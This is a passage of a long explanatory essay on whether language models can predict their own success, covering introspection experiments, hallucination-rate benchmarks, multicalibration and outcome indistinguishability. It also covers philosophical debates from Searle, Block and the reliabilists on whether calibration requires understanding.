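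Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models. If confidence scores reflect each model's own strengths, Claude should do better than Gemini on a question where Claude's confidence is high and Gemini's is low. The researchers measured how well differences in confidence matched differences in performance using Kendall's τ, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the relation is perfect. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. When they compared only models with similar overall accuracy, even this small effect disappeared on every benchmark except one in mathematics.

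On that benchmark, the average was 0.072, and the effect came from pairs in which one model had been trained to reason and the other hadn't. When asked whether they could solve a problem, many of the reasoning models tried to solve it. This is a useful way to get an accurate confidence score, but it doesn't require a model to know its limits beforehand, just as you don't need to know how strong you are to find out whether you can lift a suitcase by trying.

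For seven combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers asked the model about each question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. They compared this confidence with the share of all the models that had said "yes" about themselves. The table gives each measure's AUC for predicting whether the named model would be right.

| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | All models' confidence |
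|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |

The group predicted a model's success better than the model itself did in every case but one, where they were almost equal. A model's text sometimes contained information that its "yes" or "no" left out. On the legal questions, a simple classifier that used basic features of the question and counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning had an AUC of 0.788.

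These results are strong evidence that untrained statements of confidence contain little information specific to the model, but weaker evidence that the model lacks that information. A "yes" or "no" hides the difference between 55% and 95% confidence, and the models in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment did show a small advantage after training. A model may also have little to know about its own strengths, since the models' results mostly followed a shared pattern too.

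### Two conditions for introspection

Even a model that predicted its own success better than any outsider might not be introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. **Privileged access** requires a report to depend on internal states in a way that can't be reproduced from the input alone. **Second-order computation** requires the report to come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

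A confidence score based on a question's difficulty fails the first condition. A score based on how consistent the model's outputs are may meet the first condition but doesn't have to meet the second. A simple program could print "I'm not sure" whenever the entropy of the model's probabilities went above 1. Its reports would depend on the model's internal state without representing anything about it. Singh and colleagues give a similar example of a rule that reports tampering whenever a measurement of the activations exceeds a threshold.

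Singh and colleagues used these conditions to re-examine earlier evidence for introspection. In one kind of experiment, a model learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from its own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict many of these labels from the input words as well as the model could. When the labels had no connection to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

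In another experiment, an Anthropic researcher added a concept to a Claude model's activations, and the model sometimes reported that someone had tampered with its "thoughts". Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added trials that left the activations unchanged and instead used a prompt telling the model to be obsessed with the concept. The models often reported tampering in these trials too, and they couldn't reliably distinguish them from trials with altered activations. The models may only have detected that something was unusual.

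There is better evidence for privileged access. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same information about that behaviour, so an outsider's knowledge can't fully explain its success. However, Singh and colleagues point out that the model had special training for the task and might be simulating its own answer, which wouldn't require second-order computation. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions whether models have this access without special training, and uses a stricter comparison that accounts for how similar two models' predictions are.

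*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism that bears more directly on a model's limits. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to say that it can't answer a question about a person. If it recognises the name, as with Michael Jordan, a group of internal features suppresses this default and lets it answer. An invented name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves the default in place. When the researchers changed these features, Claude stated that Batkin was a chess player.

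This mechanism affects whether Claude answers, and it depends on which names Claude has learned. It can fail when Claude has seen a person's name often enough to recognise it but has not learned the particular fact needed to answer. People make similar mistakes. Singh and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Koriat showing that people's judgements about their own memory can rest on how familiar something seems rather than on whether they can recall it.

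### Animals that decline hard trials

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about animals, which can't describe their uncertainty in words. Suppose a monkey earns food by judging whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse, and can skip a trial for a smaller but certain reward. It learns to skip patterns of medium density, which it often gets wrong. It may be noticing its own uncertainty, or it may have learned that judging them seldom earns food. In the second case it is using a fact about the patterns, much as a model might use a question's difficulty.

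Memory tests make the second explanation less plausible, because nothing in the test shows whether the monkey remembers the answer. Even then, the monkey might be responding to a weak memory without representing that the memory is weak. According to Singh and colleagues, the philosopher Carruthers and others reinterpreted the behavioural evidence this way, and researchers made progress only when they combined such evidence with brain recordings.

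*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) applies the same approach to language models, to avoid relying on what they say about themselves. In one game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, so it does best by passing the questions it is likely to get wrong. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasing signs of using their own confidence to decide. As with the monkeys, this interpretation depends on ruling out the possibility that they used clues in the questions instead.

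Such clues are easier to rule out for models than for monkeys, because researchers can compare a model with an outsider that has the model's complete record. In an open model, they can also alter a signal about uncertainty and see whether this affects the model's decision to answer.

### How often current models guess

Users mostly see a model's limits in whether it answers or says that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of this on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm, which compares AI models, calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

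wrong answers/(wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. It was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort, according to the firm's articles *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

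The hallucination rate leaves out every question a model got right, so Claude's rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, in which each wrong answer cancels out a right one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon 54. Together with their hallucination rates, these scores imply that Claude got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Gemini got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

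The hallucination rate isn't a measure of calibration either, because the models don't state any probabilities. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of each of its answers to 500 questions and 30% sure of each of its answers to another 500. If it answers only the first group, it gets 450 right and 50 wrong and leaves 500 unanswered, so its hallucination rate is 50/550, or 9%. If it answers everything, it gets 600 right and 400 wrong, so its rate is 400/400, or 100%. Its knowledge and confidence are the same in both cases, and the rate changes only because the model answers at a lower level of confidence.

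A model can also get a low rate without knowing much. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero. To measure calibration, the firm would have to ask each model for an answer and a probability on every question, including those it would normally decline to answer.

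## Would staying calibrated everywhere require understanding?

A model that is overconfident about geography and underconfident about chemistry, as in the earlier example, can still be calibrated over the whole set of questions because the errors cancel out. It couldn't rely on this if it had to be calibrated on each subject separately. If it had to be calibrated on every group of statements that anyone could pick out, it might need to understand what the statements mean.

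### Calibration on many groups at once

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a standard called multicalibration to make predictions about people fairer. A forecaster is multicalibrated on a collection of groups if, for every group S and every probability v that she states,

|P(true | in S, stated probability v) − v| ≤ α,

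where α is a small allowance such as 0.05. The groups can overlap, and the full definition exempts up to a share α of each group.

When groups of statements differ in how often they are true, being calibrated on each group requires some discrimination. Suppose half the people in a community are certain to repay a loan and the other half are certain to default. A lender who gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying is calibrated for the community but off by 50 points for each half. Similarly, forecaster A, who gave every statement 50%, was calibrated over the two filing cabinets together but off by 40 points on each.

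Calibration on every possible group would require perfect forecasts, because one possible group contains exactly the true statements. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on groups that a reasonably simple procedure could have picked out in advance. An auditor who searches the results afterwards can always find people who did better than forecast, but they may just have been lucky.

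The clerk can build a multicalibrated forecaster by a method much like his earlier one. He starts by giving every statement 50%, then looks for a group and a stated probability where the share of true statements differs from that probability. He corrects those forecasts and repeats the search until he finds no more gaps. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the square of the gap times the share of statements affected. If he corrects only gaps of at least 10 points that affect at least 1% of the statements, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.0001. The score starts at 0.25 and can't fall below 0, so he will make at most 2,500 corrections.

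The clerk still doesn't read the statements, but someone has to tell him which groups each one belongs to. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that running the finished forecaster takes only somewhat more computation than recognising the groups. Finding the gaps can be much harder. Their method's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and they show that a general shortcut would also solve the notoriously hard machine learning problem of finding weak patterns in noisy data.

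### Groups defined by meaning

Consider equal numbers of four kinds of statement about cities.

| Example | Are the names closely associated? | Does it contain "not"? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | No | Yes | Yes |

A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated on each of four groups: statements with "not", statements without it, statements with associated names and statements without them. She is miscalibrated only on groups that combine two features, such as the statements with associated names and no "not", which are all true. Adding combined groups therefore makes the test harder.

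Passing the harder test still takes very little understanding. A program could count how often two names occur together, check for the word "not" and get all four kinds right. It would fail on "It is not the case that Paris is not in France", and its programmer would have to add a rule for double negatives. Someone who knows English can keep inventing constructions that the existing rules don't cover.

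If each group consisted of every paraphrase of a single claim, the statements in a group would be either all true or all false. A forecaster could then be calibrated on a group only by giving its statements probabilities close to 100% or close to 0%. To be calibrated on every such group, she would have to know whether every claim was true, which is far more than understanding what the claims mean. A fairer test uses broad groups, such as all unusually worded statements of well-known facts.

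Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace the list of groups with testers. A tester sees a statement labelled "true" or "false". The label is either the real one or a simulated one, drawn at random using the forecaster's probability, so a statement with a forecast of 70% gets the label "true" 70% of the time. The tester accepts or rejects the label. The forecasts pass if, for every tester in some class,

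|P(tester accepts a real label) − P(tester accepts a simulated label)| ≤ ε,

where ε is small.

Suppose a forecaster gives all the city statements 50%. A tester who knows geography can accept only correct labels, so she will accept every real label but only half the simulated ones. The gap between those rates is 0.5, so the forecasts fail. A tester who can't read English will accept both kinds equally often, so the forecasts pass. How much a forecaster has to know therefore depends on what the testers can recognise.

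Understanding a claim isn't always enough to find out whether it is true. Suppose we are given only the product of two random, very large prime numbers. Anyone who knows basic mathematics can understand the claim that the smaller prime ends in 3, but finding out whether it does may be practically impossible. A forecaster who gives every such claim 25% will satisfy all testers who can't factor the products. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about any two groups that no efficient procedure can tell apart.

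A test is harder to pass when the tester can ask for further forecasts. If a tester sees only the statement, its label and its forecast, satisfying her is roughly equivalent to multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues also consider testers who can query the forecaster about other cases, such as a medical board that asks how a program would rate the survival chances of similar patients. Someone testing forecasts about statements could ask for forecasts of each statement's paraphrases and negation.

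Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to one wording of 1,000 claims and 60% to another wording of the same claims, and 750 of the claims are true. A tester who picks out the statements that got a higher forecast than their paraphrases will find those forecasts 15 points too high and the forecasts for the paraphrases 15 points too low. Both groups contain the same claims, so the two forecasts can't both be right, however many of the claims are true. To satisfy this tester, the forecaster must give the two wordings roughly the same probability.

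A tester can also use negations to find miscalibration. The forecaster who combined B's numbers for the original statements with A's 50% for their negations was calibrated on both sets. But if a tester picked out the negations of the statements that got 90%, only 10% of them would be true, although each had a forecast of 50%.

Forecasts that satisfied such testers would meet the working standard for semantic understanding, at least on average over large groups. Producing them may take a lot of computation. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions, that the forecaster sometimes has to be far larger than the testers who can ask questions. But the proof uses specially constructed mathematical problems, so it doesn't show that paraphrase tests require a forecaster that large.

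### Could a system pass every test without understanding?

Philosophers disagree about whether any pattern of accurate answers is enough for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with Chinese texts and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by shape. People outside send in a story and questions about it. He follows the rules and sends back answers as good as a native speaker's. If the story is about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, Searle may correctly answer that the man didn't eat it without knowing that the story mentions a hamburger. He could follow any program's rules this way, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

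A common objection is that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. He replies that he could memorise the rules and follow them in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this reply assumes that no part of a person can do what the person can't. For example, someone's immune system may distinguish two viruses that she can't tell apart. Searle would add that the part of him following the rules knows only which symbol comes after which, but his opponents dispute this.

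In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It listens to two stranded people exchange messages, learns to predict their replies, and eventually takes the place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, because meaning connects language to something outside it.

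Unlike the system in Searle's story, the octopus eventually shows its lack of understanding, because it fails when a question goes beyond the conversations it has heard. The story therefore gives only weak support to the view that a system could answer everything correctly and still not understand. Language models can now answer many practical questions of this kind, though they have learned from far more text than the octopus, and often also from images.

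Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers the argument about form with a theory based on the philosopher Saul Kripke's work, in which a name refers to something because a chain of earlier uses leads back to it. People can refer to Aristotle without having met him, and Koch argues that language models can also use names with their usual reference. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the opposite view. Even if Koch is right, reference is only a small part of understanding, since someone can refer to quarks while knowing almost nothing about them.

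Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine whose programmers have recorded every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers thought up all its clever replies. He compares it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

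Block's conclusion is narrower than Searle's. He accepts that a machine with its own methods of learning and solving problems could be intelligent. If he is right, good answers don't prove understanding, but evidence about how a system produces them, including from probes and interventions on its activations, can help show whether it understands. In Searle's view, such evidence couldn't show that a program understands, because his argument applies to every program, however it organises its information.

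*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. One obvious difference is that the machine can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished the list. Block replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss recent events either.

### Understanding as a causal role

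Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects. On this view, a system understands a claim if the claim, in any wording, puts the system into a state that leads to suitable answers, inferences and actions. A stable and general sensitivity to the content of statements is therefore understanding itself, not just evidence of it. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who would credit a robot with the same implicit knowledge of meaning as a person if it behaved like a language speaker in the essential ways.

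Functionalists can still agree with Block about the list. When someone learns that a country has moved its capital, her answers to hundreds of differently worded questions change. The list's entries for those questions are unconnected, so someone would have to edit each one separately. The list gives the right answers, but it has no state that plays the role of knowing where the capital is.

Block imagines a harder case for functionalists, a computer that predicts what a philosopher will type by calculating the motion of every particle in her body. It would respond to new information as she does, but Block thinks it would only be calculating motions, not doing philosophy. A functionalist could reply that the simulated states of her brain affect each other in the same pattern as the real ones. Block offers his view as an opinion, so the example will be less persuasive to people who don't share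 it.

Calibration everywhere would show only part of what functionalists require for understanding. A system might give every statement a suitable probability but be unable to follow an instruction or draw a conclusion, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein require a model to use its representation of truth. Functionalism also allows for degrees of understanding. A model could count as understanding simple statements to some extent if its activations reflect the effect of "not", even if they separate true statements from false ones less well when the statements contain a few typos.

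### Reliability without insight

Someone can also hold reliable beliefs without any idea why they are reliable. Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes reliability in situations like the present one from reliability across all or many uses of a process. Calibration on one set of questions differs from calibration everywhere in much the same way.

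Dunn's *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* extends the theory to degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences. He argues that a process that produces credences is reliable if it is calibrated, not if its credences are close to 100% for truths and 0% for falsehoods. His example involves spotting birds in trees by their colour.

| What the observer sees | Confidence that the bird is there | How often it is there | Brier score |
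|---|---|---|---|
| Blue patch, perhaps a blue jay | 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| Red patch, perhaps a cardinal | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Blue patch, perhaps a blue jay | 60% | 95% | 0.17 |

Having 60% confidence in the blue jay earns a better Brier score than having 70% confidence in the cardinal. Yet 60% is far too low for the blue jay, while 70% is the best possible number for the cardinal because red berries also produce red patches. Dunn concludes that the Brier score measures the wrong thing for this purpose. On his account, an observer could have highly reliable credences about birds using only patches of colour.

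In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang considers the theory that a credence is justified if a calibrated process produced it, but prefers a version that also takes account of evidence. In the town where it rains every other day, a calibrated 50% seems unjustified if the forecaster can see a calendar. Tang has also written about the philosopher Frank Ramsey's early version of reliabilism, in which a reasonable degree of belief in a conclusion matches how often the rule behind it leads to true conclusions. This leaves open which rule to use, since "it rains on half of all days" and "it rains on even dates" give different answers for the same day.

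Two well-known cases suggest that reliability isn't enough for knowledge or justification. Keith Lehrer imagines Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly implanted a device that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Laurence BonJour imagines Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who believes that the president is in New York but has no evidence about the president's location or about his own powers. Both philosophers say that these beliefs aren't knowledge. Some reliabilists add conditions to exclude such cases, and others accept that the beliefs are knowledge.

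Truetemp and Norman understand what their beliefs mean but not why they are right, so their cases don't show that someone could be reliable without semantic understanding. Forecaster B is a better example of that, since she can't read the statements at all.

Other philosophers use "understanding" for the grasp of a subject. Jonathan Kvanvig ties it to seeing how pieces of information fit together and explain each other, and Stephen Grimm ties it to seeing how one thing depends on another. A student might memorise every textbook fact about the tides and still be unable to say what would happen if the Moon were farther away. A forecaster who had only memorised facts would do badly on tests with enough new statements about what would happen in changed conditions. Calibration on groups of such statements, where the answers differ, would therefore be some evidence of this kind of understanding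 too.

Understanding doesn't guarantee calibration, though. Catherine Elgin points out that scientists often understand a subject through useful falsehoods, such as the ideal gas model's assumption that molecules take up no space. As a simpler example, people can understand every word of a trick question and still be overconfident.

### Does the confidence belong to the model?

A calibrated score computed from a model's output may not be the model's own degree of confidence. The clerk's corrected scores, for example, depend on his table of past results. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what researchers mean when they say a model is 80% sure of something.

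They first claim that researchers usually mean "confidence" literally. Researchers talk about a model's confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which isn't a claim about the next token, so the word can't just be shorthand for token probabilities. Researchers also want more than a useful number. Many hope to build honest models and worry that a model might merely imitate a calibrated person, which would make no sense if they didn't think a model could have confidence of its own. Some researchers seem to use the term more loosely. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts how a speaker defended talk of models' "beliefs" because it helps to analyse the models' decisions.

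Their second claim is that models may have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. A model that can navigate a world described in text and then describe its layout might have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it might just be using statistical patterns in language. Probes show that activations contain information about truth, but they would also contain it if they encoded a desire that happened to correlate with truth. A tag that marks statements as true or false also isn't enough by itself to count as a degree of confidence.

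Finally, Keeling and Street claim that current methods might not measure credences even if models have them. Suppose someone asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives its next token these probabilities: 50% for "Yes", 10% for other words that mean yes, 20% for "No", 12% for "Probably" and 8% for irrelevant words. The model's credence could be 50% if only "Yes" counts, 60% if all the affirmative words do, or 75% if it is the affirmative share of affirmative and negative answers. None of these numbers accounts for "Probably", and all may change if someone rephrases the question.

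Repeated sampling has a similar problem because the results depend on the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full range of tokens. But they know of no mechanism that guarantees that the frequencies of a model's answers reflect its credences.

Calibration on one set of questions can't be used to choose between 50%, 60% and 75%, because a clerk could recalibrate scores calculated in any of the three ways. Calibration across different wordings would be more informative, because it would at least answer the objection that the number depends on an arbitrary choice of question.

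More recently, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) infers a single degree of belief from a model's answers and tests whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions generally improve with a model's capability, and in highly capable models they are accurate enough that Smolin considers it useful to describe those models as having beliefs. This partly answers Keeling and Street's doubts about measurement. It is weaker evidence on whether credences exist, because a number can predict behaviour without corresponding to any one state inside the model.

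*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models were confident and accurate when given good evidence, but had low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. Irrelevant evidence shouldn't change a rational person's confidence, so the models only partly behaved as if they had credences. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) criticises arguments meant to debunk all talk of mental states in language models. Weakening those arguments doesn't in itself show that models have credences.

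### What could anyone actually build?

A complete table of statements and their truth values is logically possible. It would be calibrated on every group of statements and pass every test with paraphrases and negations. If Block is right about his machine, such a table would understand nothing, so staying calibrated everywhere doesn't logically require understanding.

The table would be easier to store than to fill in. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and assumes for the sake of argument that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. With one bit for each truth value, a table of those would take up 125 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives. A person filling it in at one sentence per second would need about 32 million years.

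The table also has to account for context, since the truth of "It is also the largest city" depends on the sentence before it. There are 10³⁰ pairs of sentences, and Block's hour-long conversation of 100 sentences has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. A logically possible machine is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't show what we should conclude about a system that somebody has built.

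Any system small enough to exist has to work out most of its answers from much less information than the table contains. One way is to store each fact once and use it for all its wordings, negations and consequences, which amounts to organising information by meaning. A system can also save space by relying on topic, style or familiar phrases, but testers who understand English can look for statements where those clues give the wrong answer. Answering 50% whenever the wording is unfamiliar would also fail, because the system would be badly underconfident on well-known facts in unusual wording, and the testers can pick out that group.

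This makes it plausible that a feasible system would need to organise information by meaning to stay calibrated for such testers, but nobody has proved it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that recognising the groups is enough to build a multicalibrated forecaster, but not that the forecaster must recognise them the way people do. A very large collection of surface rules might cover almost everything testers think of, even if each rule handles only a few constructions. The system might also rely on a second model to recognise paraphrases, as in semantic entropy. Anyone looking for understanding would then have to consider both models together, which is the situation Searle and his critics disagree about.

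Researchers could look for the difference by changing one fact inside a system, such as the location of a capital city. If the system stores the fact once and organises its information by meaning, its answers should change however the question is worded, as should its answers to related questions about distances, embassies and flights. If it relies on many separate rules, some of the answers should stay the same.
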